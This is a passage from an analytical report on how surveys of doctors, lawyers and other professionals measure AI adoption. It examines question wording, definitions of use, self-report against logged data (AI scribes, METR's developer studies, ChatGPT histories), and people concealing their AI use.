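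The most comparable figures for physicians are therefore 38, 48 and 72 percent. That is still almost double the 2023 figure, so the press release was roughly right about the overall rise. The choice of series matters more for the pace. Named use rose by 10 points between the first two surveys and by 24 between the last two, which looks like acceleration. If the AMA's combined figure follows the 38 percent, the series becomes 38, 66 and 81, and the rises are 28 and then 15 points, which looks like levelling off. An official deciding how urgently to write rules could draw opposite conclusions from the same survey answers.

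Even the better series is not perfectly consistent, because the AMA added the "uncertain" option in 2024. In 2023, physicians who didn't know what their practice offered had to pick "none", guess or skip the question. The 38 percent is comparable with the later figures if most of them picked "none", but slightly too high if some guessed at a use.

In 2026 the AMA also lengthened the list from 15 uses to 17, adding chatbots for patients and simulated patients for training. A longer list can only raise the share of physicians who name at least one use, but presumably few use one of the new items and none of the other 15.

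The AMA's 2026 results also include "qualified partial responses", whereas the 2023 and 2024 results came from completed questionnaires only. Of the 1,692 physicians who took part in 2026, 1,342 answered the question about use and 1,163 answered the one about loss of skills. If about 1,163 physicians finished, then about 180 of the 1,342 did not. Even if only half of those 180 used AI, the figure for physicians who finished would be 75 percent instead of the reported 72, so this change probably matters little.

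The AMA also reports the average number of AI uses per physician, which rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. This average must include physicians who don't use AI, because the seven most common uses alone add up to 1.8 per respondent, or 2.5 per user, which is more than 2.3. If the AMA calculated both averages in the same way, dividing each by the share of physicians who use AI gives about 2.9 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026. That would mean nearly all the growth came from new users rather than from more uses per user.

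The AMA's figure of 88 percent for concern about skill loss also depends on how concern is defined, since it counts physicians who are "very, somewhat, or mildly concerned". Seventy percent are very or somewhat concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in training), but only 28 percent are that concerned about their own skills.

In its two pages on methodology, the AMA gives the wording of the question about use, lists the changes between waves and warns that these "limit strict comparability". It doesn't give the source of the physicians' names, the number invited, the response rate or any weighting, so readers can't judge how much volunteer bias may have affected the 72 percent. The AMA could have drawn a good sample, because it keeps a national file of physicians. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report that they took a random sample of 10,000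 family doctors and internists from that file and expected about 5 percent to respond.

### Lawyers: anywhere from 41 to 89 percent

Four surveys published in 2026, all sponsored by companies that sell products to lawyers, found rates of AI use in the legal profession ranging from 41 to 89 percent. The lowest figure is from Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), where 41 percent of respondents at law firms said their organisation already uses generative AI. In 8am's survey, 69 percent of legal professionals used it for work, as LawNext reports. The 83 percent in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers AI of any kind. The highest figure, 89 percent, is from Clio's survey of the UK and Ireland, according to the Law Gazette.

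| Sponsor | Who answered | Unit | Fieldwork | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Institute | 1,514 professionals in 27 countries, from company lists, all familiar with AI; result is for law firms only | Organisation | October–November 2025 | Organisation is "already using" generative AI | 41% |
| 8am, in LawNext | Over 1,300 legal professionals, almost all in the US, including paralegals and support staff | Person | 19 September–18 October 2025 | Uses generative AI for work; no period given | 69% |
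| Bloomberg Law | Over 700 lawyers | Person | Published June 2026 | Uses AI at work | 83% |
| Clio, in Law Gazette | Over 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland | Person | Published 2026 | Uses AI tools "in some capacity" | 89% |

A good part of the spread comes from whether the question is about the person or the organisation. Two of the surveys asked about both. Across all the professions that the Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed, 57 percent of respondents used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 40 percent said that their organisation used generative AI. In the 8am survey, 69 percent used generative AI themselves, and 46 percent said that their firm had adopted general-purpose AI tools. Asking about the organisation instead of the person lowered the figures by 17 and 23 points, compared with a gap of 28 points between the Thomson Reuters and 8am figures for lawyers.

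The 8am result is odd, though, because 45 percent of its respondents were in solo practices, where the lawyer is essentially the firm. If every solo practitioner gave the same answer to both questions, the gap among everyone else would have to be about 42 points. It seems more likely that some solo practitioners who use ChatGPT don't think of their firm as having adopted it. In that case, the two questions differ in how much commitment they imply, as well as in whether they cover the lawyer or the firm.

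The 41 percent is the share of people at law firms who said their firm uses generative AI, not the share of firms that use it, and several of those people could work at the same firm. This can make a large difference when big firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of American businesses of all kinds, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

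The Thomson Reuters survey had the strictest screening but the lowest result. The company excluded anyone unfamiliar with AI, which should have raised its figure. It also set quotas for how much respondents already knew about AI, which could have moved the figure either way, because knowledge and use tend to go together.

Broad wording probably raised the two highest figures. "AI" covers older tools, such as software that sorts documents for a lawsuit, as well as chatbots. "In some capacity" could include someone who tried a chatbot once. In the 8am survey, only 19 percent of respondents chose "never" when asked how often they use generative AI. This implies that 81 percent use it at least occasionally, 12 points more than the headline 69 percent. Some of them may have had private use in mind, but with a slightly different question 8am could still have published a figure within 2 points of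 Bloomberg Law's.

Other differences could each be worth several points:

- Firm size: Clio's US surveys, as the North Carolina Bar Association summarises them, found AI in use among 71 percent of solo practitioners, 75 percent of small firms and 86 percent of mid-sized ones. More than four in five of 8am's respondents were in practices with five lawyers or fewer.
- Job: 24 percent of 8am's respondents were paralegals and 12 percent were administrative or support staff, while Bloomberg Law's were all lawyers.
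- Date: Bloomberg Law published about eight months after 8am finished its fieldwork, and AI use was growing.
- Country: Clio's 89 percent is for the UK and Ireland, and 8am's respondents were American.

The published results don't show how much each of these contributed. Clio's figure is 20 points higher than 8am's, but the two surveys differ in country, wording, sponsor and probably date. Averaging the four results wouldn't help, because three are figures for people and one is for organisations, so the average wouldn't describe anything. A single sponsor could test the effect of wording cheaply by randomly giving half of its respondents the 8am wording and the other half the Clio wording.

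### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Such a split would probably show a sizeable difference, judging by the Census Bureau's business survey. Until October 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November it began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which covers marketing, administration and finance. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose immediately from about 10 percent to 17 percent. In professional services, the category that includes law firms, Allen reports a rise of 10.6 percentage points, to about 33 percent. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but so many firms are unlikely to have taken up AI in the same month the question changed.

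The St. Louis Fed economists also used European data to predict what a broader question would find. European firms had answered both kinds of question, and use for any purpose was on average five times as common as use in production. That ratio implied that about 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. When American firms answered the new question later, half that share reported using AI. The economists suggest that the European survey records more use because it lists eight specific technologies, while the American one has a single general question with a few examples. So even when readers know that a definition is too narrow, they can't reliably correct for it with a ratio from another survey.

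### Does wording change what practitioners think?

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, ordered or introduced. Researchers can test for one by giving different versions of a survey to randomly assigned groups and comparing the answers. Without that comparison, readers may suspect that a question that looks slanted changed the answers, but they can't show that it did.

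The AMA's survey may have encouraged favorable answers about AI. It asked physicians "how much of an advantage" AI tools give to their ability to care for patients, and 76 percent saw an advantage. A neutral question would have asked whether AI makes care better, worse or neither. The order of the questions may have mattered too. All 1,692 respondents answered the question about advantages, 1,342 the one about use and 1,163 the one about loss of skills. If the numbers fell because people quit partway through, the survey asked about the benefits of AI first and loss of skills near the end. The AMA does not mention varying the order, so we can't tell from its results whether the order affected the answers.

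Randomised tests on clinicians have mostly found little effect from changes in wording. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which is meant to suggest that software supports doctors instead of replacing them. Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested a similar term on doctors, nurses and other clinical staff in the American Midwest. They sent 227 people one of two questionnaires, which differed only in whether they used the term "artificial intelligence" or "augmented human intelligence", and 93 replied. On six questions about familiarity, use, excitement and worry, the average answers differed by between 0.04 and 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

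The result rules out a very large effect from the change of name, but not a moderate one. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.65 points, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues considered differences below one point to have little practical significance. Officials who look at percentages instead might consider some of those differences important. Among staff who saw "augmented human intelligence", 36 percent worried that it would complicate their jobs, against 23 percent of those who saw "artificial intelligence". With about 43 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 19 percentage points, so this 13-point gap is not evidence that the friendlier name backfired, but a study of this size could also miss a real difference that large. Most of the staff had also answered, or at least had the chance to answer, an earlier survey that used "artificial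 intelligence".

Describing AI as accurate doesn't seem to change clinicians' interest in it much either. Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, asked 585 clinicians whether they would want AI support when assessing depression. Before answering, each clinician read one of three randomly assigned introductions, which either gave no information about the AI's accuracy, told them to assume it was highly accurate, or presented data on its accuracy. Interest did not differ significantly between the groups, and the introductions explained only about 1 percent of the variation in answers. Because of a fault in the survey software, the researchers knew which introduction clinicians had seen only for those recruited through Prolific, so the comparison covers a little over half of the sample.

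Kim and colleagues gave 420 physicians a fictional AI tool called MedAssist and randomly varied how much information each physician got about it. More information made no detectable difference to physicians' confidence or to their view of whether the tool improved care. Physicians deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant trusted MedAssist about 0.2 points less on a five-point scale than those deciding whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and could be a fluke. If the difference is real, it makes sense for physicians to be warier of software when the decision is riskier. Surveys that ask whether doctors trust AI without naming a task are then harder to interpret, since each doctor may have a different task in mind.

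Studies of other groups have found larger effects. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), 397 members of the public each rated one of ten terms, chosen at random. The term explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed and 18 percent of the variation in how competent it seemed. People considered "artificial intelligence" more competent than "algorithms" or "decision support systems", although all three names could describe the same product. The effect may have been smaller among clinicians because "artificial intelligence" is much closer to "augmented human intelligence" than to "decision support system". A hospital survey about decision support and a national one about AI may therefore not be comparable, even if both concern the same software.

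Wording affects even experts' answers. AI researchers are not one of the three professions here, but they know the subject better than most. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked them some questions in two logically equivalent forms: by what year an event would have, say, a 50 percent chance of happening, or how likely it was to happen within a given number of years. It reports that the form affected the answers to every prediction question. With no good basis for preferring either form, it averaged the two. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), again assigned respondents to the two forms at random. Surveys that ask lawyers when AI will change billing, or doctors when they expect to adopt a tool, usually publish the answer to one form only, and a different form might well have given a different date.

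Agree/disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it is. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys in AI research and governance, lists it among their known limitations. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate, from research on surveys of people, that the effect is around 10 percent. That estimate is not specific to AI or to professionals, but it allows a rough check. In the small American preprint discussed earlier, 87 percent of clinicians agreed that generative AI is useful in patient care. Subtracting 10 points leaves 77 percent, still a large majority. A result of 55 percent would drop to 45 percent and no longer be a majority.

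Rating scales can have a similar weakness. The AMA asked physicians to rate the importance of 21 conditions for adopting AI, and a majority rated 19 of them as important. Each result could support a press release calling that condition a priority, but together the ratings don't show which conditions to address first. Ranking questions, which the AMA used elsewhere in the survey, make respondents choose among the options.

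*Surveys Considered Harmful?* also warns against presenting benefits and risks as a simple trade-off. The AMA's question about whether physicians are more excited or more concerned comes close to doing this, and 40 percent said they were equally excited and concerned. That group could include doctors with no strong feelings and doctors who love the note-taking software but are alarmed about patient privacy.

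The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about definitions of use than about slanted attitude questions, at least among clinicians. Changing what counts as use moved results by 7 to 26 points in the examples above, while the experiments on clinicians found small effects or none. But those experiments were few and tested mild changes. None put benefits before risks for one group and risks before benefits for another, so the suspicion about the AMA's question order remains unconfirmed.

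### Asking the same question again

A flawed definition does little harm to comparisons over time if the question stays the same, because the error stays steady. Reinhart and Tibshirani defend biased samples on the same grounds. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed American surveys of AI use at work and found estimates ranging from 5 to about 40 percent of firms and from 20 to 40 percent of workers. Yet every survey with results over time showed rapid growth. The Census Bureau's old question almost certainly missed many firms that used AI, but Allen could still use it to show that adoption had grown by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which would have been impossible to calculate by comparing answers to the old question with answers to the new one.

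The same reasoning supports the AMA's series of 38, 48 and 72 percent. The changes to the list and to the treatment of unfinished questionnaires probably shifted the result by a few points at most, much less than the 24-point rise since 2024.

Even when a question stays the same, people's understanding of it can change. The AMA acknowledges that part of the 24-point rise in reported use between 2024 and 2026 may reflect physicians getting better at recognising AI in tools they already had. Over that period, the share who were uncertain fell by 9 points and the share reporting no use fell by 15. If all 9 points came from doctors who discovered they had already been using AI, 15 points of growth would remain. Some of those who answered "no use" in 2024 may also have been mistaken, so the true growth could be smaller, but many of them would have had to be mistaken to account for all 15 points.

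Stable wording helps less when comparing groups, because a narrow definition can miss more users in one group than in another. Allen's figures imply that under the Census Bureau's old question, about 22 percent of professional services firms and 5 percent of manufacturers used AI, a ratio of nearly five to one. Under the broader question, the figures rose to about 33 and 12 percent, a ratio below three to one. Anyone who used the old question to decide which industries needed attention would have underestimated AI use in manufacturing, no matter how consistently the bureau asked it.

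## What practitioners report and what records show

A survey with a representative sample and a clear question can still give a wrong picture of what people do, because respondents may be wrong about their own behaviour. Most claims about use and effects in practitioner surveys rely on self-report, which is a person's own account of their behaviour, or of what a tool does for them, with no record to check it against. A few researchers have collected both answers and records, so we can see how much the two can differ.

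### Doctors with AI scribes

The most useful of these studies is *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein et al., 2026). It followed 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who started using an AI scribe, a tool that records a visit and drafts the note, between December 2024 and February 2025. About 90 days later, 252 of them answered a survey that asked, "How does the AI scribe tool impact the time you spend on documentation?" The researchers also had the audit log from the electronic health record (EHR), which shows how many minutes each physician spent actively working on notes. They compared those minutes in the 12 weeks before a physician started with a later 12 weeks, leaving a four-week gap for getting used to the tool.

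In the survey, 86.5 percent of physicians said the scribe had reduced their documentation time (32.5 percent "significantly" and 54.0 percent "somewhat"). In the log, average documentation time fell by about a fifth, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. The survey alone would have shown the direction of the change correctly.

The study had no control group, so the scribe may not have caused the whole fall. Physicians chose whether to adopt it, and those who sign up during an unusually heavy spell of paperwork tend to see the load ease anyway. After adoption, documentation time was half a minute per hour lower for every additional 10 percent of visits in which a physician used the scribe. Physicians used it in 58.7 percent of visits on average, which would account for about 3 of the 4.9 minutes. This estimate is rough because they also chose which visits to record, but Mass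 General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a larger study, with a comparison group, that also linked scribes to less documentation time.

The survey was much worse at identifying which physicians had saved time, since those who reported big savings were not detectably the ones whose logged time had fallen most. Each additional minute in the change in a physician's logged time multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 0.975 (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01). The interval includes 1, which would mean no relationship.

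The researchers' model also gives the two probabilities needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. It predicted a 42.5 percent chance that a physician whose documentation time fell by 20 minutes per hour would answer "significantly decreases", and a 31.1 percent chance for a physician whose time did not change.

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.425}{0.311} \approx 1.4$$

If a reader thinks a physician is equally likely to have had the 20-minute fall or no fall, learning that the physician answered "significantly decreases" should raise the reader's belief in the fall from 50 to about 58 percent. Even that small increase is uncertain, because the intervals around the predicted chances of that answer overlap (29.3 to 55.7 percent with the fall and 24.1 to 38.1 percent without it).

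A 20-minute fall is also extreme, because the average physician initially spent only 22 minutes per hour on notes. For a fall of 5 minutes, about the average, the same odds ratio gives a predicted chance of roughly 34 percent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and belief rises from 50 to 52 percent.

The model leaves out the ten physicians who said that the scribe had increased their time, because they were too few to analyse. Of the other 242, 34 percent answered "significantly decreases". The model implies that about 31 percent would have given that answer even if nobody's documentation time had changed. So if doctors elsewhere respond as these did, the survey would give nearly the same results at a hospital where the scribe saved 5 minutes an hour as at one where it saved nothing.

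### Were the doctors wrong?

The physicians may not have been wrong, because the log is an imperfect check on their answers. The survey question was about the scribe's effect on documentation time, while the log shows how that time changed from one season to the next. A physician whose patients became sicker in the spring could spend as long on notes as before and still be right that the scribe had helped. Changes like that would weaken the link between answers and logs even if every physician judged the tool perfectly.

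The study was also too small to show that the answers carry no information. If the true odds ratio were 0.94, at the favourable end of the interval, about 61 percent of physicians with a 20-minute fall would answer "significantly decreases". The likelihood ratio would then be nearly 2, which is still modest evidence but stronger than a ratio of 1.4.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the physicians felt real relief from mental load. A doctor with a scribe no longer has to remember the whole conversation until there is time to write it down, and this could feel like saved time even when the minutes do not change. On this reading, some physicians gained relief rather than time. Most of the measured savings came from physicians who had been slow at documentation, while those who were already quick had little time to save. The researchers did not test the mental-load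 explanation, though they cite earlier studies in which clinicians reported less mental effort.

The explanation matters to a hospital paying for the scribe. If managers read "86.5 percent save time" and book more patients into each session, the doctors who gained only relief will lose it. But if the hospital wants to reduce exhaustion, it needs to know how the work feels, and a survey is a sensible way to find out. A question about mental effort would have been better for that purpose than one about time.

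### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known case of people misjudging how AI affects their speed comes from software development rather than medicine, law or teaching. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took about 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

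The slowdown no longer applies, since coding tools have improved enormously since then. The misperception may have lasted longer, because a better model doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without one. But large effects are probably harder to misjudge than small ones. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest something similar about their physicians, noting that those whose documentation time fell most were somewhat more likely to report a significant decrease.

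Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

An example from METR shows how the two kinds of answer can differ without anybody making a mistake. Someone spends 90 percent of a week on ordinary work and 10 percent using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, all that work would have taken

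$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

weeks. A claim to be 3.9 times as fast is therefore accurate. But nobody would have spent three weeks building that website by hand, and the employer may barely notice that it exists. The same could happen with a teacher who used to write one worksheet and now has AI produce five versions of it. Asked how long the five would have taken by hand, the teacher could truthfully report hours of savings and still go home at the usual time. This may be part of the reason why, in the British survey described earlier, more teachers said that AI had eased their workload than said that they worked fewer hours.

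METR doubts the size of even the lower figures. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made them more realistic. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

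The answers were fairly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for answers that didn't make sense. But consistency is a weak check on accuracy, because a person with a settled wrong impression will also answer consistently. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR points out that this is close to what the developers in its trial believed at about that time, though the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the survey respondents may still be right, but the comparison shows that two sets of self-reports can agree even when one of them conflicts with a measurement.

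Volunteer bias is also a problem, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. METR recommends that AI companies running similar surveys question managers or productivity researchers instead of workers. It seems doubtful that this would improve surveys in hospitals and law firms, because a manager who chose the software has a reason to think well of it and sees less of the work than the workers do.

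According to METR, surveys have generally given higher estimates of AI's effect on productivity than field experiments have. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of the difference must come from better tools. The only study METR knows of that compared the two methods on the same people and the same measure is its own trial of 16 developers.

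### Reported use and logged use

Reports of use should be more accurate than reports of effects, but research on older technology gives reason to doubt even reports of use. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, summarised in Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, combined 106 comparisons of logged digital media use with the same people's reports of it. The two correlated only moderately, and the reports were rarely accurate. Indeemo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells research tools that compete with questionnaires, but Parry and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published in a leading journal.

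*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public. AI sites made up about 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's. The researchers also asked people in the public sample how often they thought they used AI, and the answers correlated moderately with the logs.

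Some of that disagreement arises because the log was incomplete. It covered only visits in the Chrome browser and had no data from phone apps. Someone who used ChatGPT every day, but only in the phone app, would truthfully report daily use while the log showed none.

A moderate correlation between reported and actual use is also weaker evidence about a survey's headline figure than it may seem. It shows that reports are an unreliable way to rank people from light to heavy users, but the average could still be about right if people made large random errors in both directions. Conversely, if everyone reported exactly twice their true use, the correlation would be perfect and the average would be double the true figure. The UCSF survey looks more like the case of random errors.

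Errors in reported use aren't purely random, though. According to Indeemo, an earlier study by Scharkow found that different factors predicted over-reporting and under-reporting of internet use. If younger doctors tended to overstate their use of AI and older ones to understate it, a survey would exaggerate the gap between them, even if the overall average was accurate. That would weaken the argument that comparisons between groups are more reliable than estimates of how much people use AI. No study cited here has tested whether doctors err in this way.

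In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) compared the answers of 24 survey respondents with 24 donated ChatGPT histories to see which kinds of answer are most accurate. No person's answers were linked to a history. Amounts of use were similar in the two groups. Sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same, and the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed (interval 0 to 4).

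The descriptions of that use were much further apart:

- Prompts: the share of people who typically wrote a short paragraph was 54 points higher in the survey than in the logs, while the share who typically wrote one short sentence was 42 points lower.
- Range of tasks: the median person named two broad types of task in the survey, while the median log contained four.
- Kinds of task: coding and translation were each about 40 points less common in the survey than in the logs.

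Voncken's explanation is that people remember the long, careful prompt and forget the quick follow-ups. The survey also asked what people "usually" do, which could lead them to name only one or two main uses. Both explanations are plausible, but the groups were tiny, and a program had to sort the logged prompts into types of task. In a check, only 23 percent of the prompts it labelled as brainstorming belonged there, though it did considerably better on writing and studying. A task counted towards a person's total only if it appeared in at least five prompts and at least a tenth of their history. That would remove stray errors but not systematic ones, so some of the gap between two types and four may come from the program's mistakes.

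If the pattern is real, surveys of professionals will tend to miss small, routine uses. A lawyer asked about AI may recall the contract that AI drafted and forget the dozen times it reworded an e-mail. Listing specific uses, as the AMA's survey does with its 17 items, should help because people then only have to recognise a use instead of recalling it unprompted.

### Admitting to AI use

People may also remember accurately but prefer not to say. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, can affect even anonymous surveys because people also like to look good to themselves. For AI, the most discussed evidence comes from students, who again are not in one of the three professions.

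In research described in the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked undergraduates about their own use of AI and their peers' use. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, 60 percent of 338 students said they used AI, while 90 percent believed the average student did. The researchers asked about peers on the theory that people who hide their own behaviour have no reason to hide other people's. Imas concludes that true use is probably close to 90 percent.

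The 30-point gap is weaker evidence of hidden use than it looks. The University of Chicago presents the two percentages as estimates of the same thing, but the 90 percent figure is the share of students who answered yes about an average student. If 60 percent of students use AI, an average student probably does, so every well-informed student could answer yes. Students could therefore produce both figures even if they all answered honestly and knew how common AI use was.

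Comparing frequencies avoids this problem. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says that the median answer for other students' AI use was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for respondents' own use was zero to one. But students may overestimate their peers' use because they notice the laptops with ChatGPT open and not the ones without it. The Hechinger Report points out that students have long overestimated how much their classmates drink, and those estimates are not taken as evidence of heavy drinking.

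To find out which explanation was right, the researchers asked another 98 undergraduates why the gap existed. Most pointed to shame. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. These answers make stigma a credible motive, but they are students' theories about other students. At least one thought instead that a small group of users had made everyone think AI was more common than it was. Imas also mentions seeing ChatGPT on screens all over the classroom, a sight that could mislead students too, and acknowledges that only records from students' computers could settle the matter.

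At a liberal arts college, the gap almost disappeared when researchers asked for percentages. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students what share of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. The average estimate from 474 students was 64.5 percent, and 62.0 percent of the same students said that they used it at least occasionally themselves. "Regularly" is stricter than "occasionally", so a fairer comparison might show a wider gap. Still, these figures show little sign of the mass concealment that the Chicago results seem to suggest. Groups with higher use also gave higher estimates for their peers, which suggests that people generalise from their own surroundings.

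A list experiment is a better way to detect hidden behaviour because it doesn't depend on what people believe about others. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give both the same list of statements, except that one group's list also includes the sensitive one. Respondents say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive behaviour directly. If the average count is 2.0 without the sensitive statement and 2.3 with it, then about 30 percent of people have done what it describes.

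Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. The rate of cheating with AI was almost three times as high in the list experiment as when they asked students directly. This is the strongest evidence here that people conceal their use of AI, but students have obvious reasons to deny cheating. A teacher who drafts a lesson plan with ChatGPT breaks no rule in most schools and has much less reason to conceal it.

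The evidence that working professionals face stigma for using AI comes mostly from their own accounts. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, used an AI system to interview 1,250 people about AI at work. In the general sample of 1,000, of whom 17 percent worked in education, 69 percent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". But these people did tell the interviewer, so people who hide their AI use from colleagues may still report it in a survey. British GPs may be more cautious if they suspect that their employer would object, as Blease and colleagues warned, but none of the studies described here included a list experiment with GPs.

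There is no standard fix for social desirability bias in surveys. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) review the common remedies in *The Social Desirability Atlas* and find that some fail because they confuse respondents or make the question seem more sensitive. For example, an elaborate promise of secrecy could make a doctor wonder what is wrong with using AI. The bias can distort stated opinions as well as reports of behaviour. When a survey asks doctors whether they worry about patient privacy, "no" is an uncomfortable answer.

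### Assistant or substitute?

People's descriptions of their AI use in Anthropic's interviews also differed from the use recorded in its logs. Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and the AI work on a task together, from automation, in which the AI does the task. In the interviews, 65 percent of people described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, 47 percent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 percent automation, with the rest unclassified.

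The two figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that professionals exaggerate how much of the work they still do, though some probably do. Suppose that 100 people each do ten tasks with AI. Sixty-five of them work together with it on six tasks and hand over four, and the other 35 work with it on two and hand over eight. If everyone describes AI's main role correctly, 65 percent will say augmentation, but only 460 of the 1,000 tasks, or 46 percent, are augmentation. That difference is close to the gap in Anthropic's figures.

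The interviews and the logs also covered different people. Anthropic recruited its interviewees through platforms for paid online work, and they may use other companies' products for some tasks, while the logs came from Claude users. A conversation can also look more automated than it is. If a lawyer asks for a draft clause and then spends an hour rewriting it in a word processor, the log contains only the request and the draft.

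Anthropic lists most of these possibilities, and also that people may misdescribe their own use. Later, when discussing limitations, it calls the difference a "gap between perception and practice", which claims more than the data support. A difference of this size would be about as likely if everyone had answered accurately as if many had not, so it is little evidence of misreporting. Anthropic could run a much better test by interviewing Claude users and classifying those same users' conversations. It plans something similar with scientists who receive its grants.

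### When reports run high and when they run low

The direction of the error probably depends on what respondents stand to gain or lose. Imas expects students to under-report AI use where teachers disapprove of it, and employees to over-report it where managers encourage it. Solicitors have a reason to overstate their use if their firm has just bought AI licences for everyone and said it will review who uses them, and to understate it if their firm bans public chatbots. A national survey of lawyers includes both groups, so the errors may partly cancel.

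Some evidence suggests that doctors under-report breaking rules. Adler-Milstein and colleagues cite a study in which trainee paediatricians reported fewer breaches of their working-hour limits than were found when their shifts were reconstructed from electronic health records. That study wasn't about AI, but a hospital that forbids putting patient details into a chatbot should expect few doctors to report doing so, and a low figure in a survey would be poor evidence that the ban works.

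People also tend to underreport their use of AI when the use is brief or the AI is built into other software. They are more likely to overestimate the time it saves, especially if they chose the tool and like it. METR's trial is the clearest example. The UCSF survey differs slightly because the physicians reported only the direction of the change, and the average did fall. If the survey had asked for minutes, their answers could have been too high or too low.

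Candour can also change from year to year, which makes trends harder to interpret. Imas expects the shame about AI to fade as institutions settle on rules for it. If that happens, reported use will rise even where real use stays the same. Among British GPs, reported AI use rose from 25 to 52 percent. If one user in five concealed it in the first survey and none did in the second, the true starting figure was 31 percent, and the rise was 21 points instead of 27. Changing candour could explain the whole rise only if more than half of the GPs who used AI in 2025 denied it in an anonymous survey, which is very unlikely.

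## How quickly survey findings go out of date

Survey figures on AI can be badly wrong by the time they are published, most obviously because more practitioners have started using the tools since the survey was taken. The tools also change, so an opinion may be about a product that no longer exists. And people gradually come to mean something different by "using AI".

The January 2025 survey of British GPs shows how quickly AI products change. Blease and colleagues reused their 2024 questionnaire unchanged to compare the two years. Its list of tools still included Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini almost a year earlier, but not Heidi Health, an AI scribe. Of the 249 GPs who used generative AI, 44 wrote in Heidi under "other". No listed tool except ChatGPT was chosen by as many. The true number of Heidi users was probably higher, because people are more likely to tick a box than type an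 answer.

"Using AI" has also come to cover more. In 2023 a lawyer who used generative AI was mostly typing requests into a chatbot. By late 2025, 15 percent of the professionals surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute said their organisation used agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Other lawyers become users without seeking AI out. LawNext reports that 52 percent of firms that had adopted AI tools made for lawyers told 8am they did so partly because the AI came with software they already used and trusted.

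### How far behind was the 8am survey?

8am has surveyed legal professionals about generative AI three times. The first survey, published as MyCase's *Legal Industry Report 2024* (2024), ran in August and September 2023. Nicole Black, who writes the reports, says 27 percent of respondents used generative AI for work in 2023 and 31 percent in 2024 (Black, 2025, in *How firms use AI, financial, remote work technology*). In the third survey, 69 percent did.

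LawNext dates the first two figures to 2024 and 2025, when the reports came out. Anyone who dated the third in the same way would take 69 percent as a figure for 2026. In fact the fieldwork ended on 18 October 2025, and 8am (2026) released the results on 5 March 2026, four and a half months later. If the second and third surveys were a year apart and growth continued at the same pace, the share on publication day was

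$$69 + 4.5 \times \frac{69 - 31}{12} \approx 83 \text{ percent}$$

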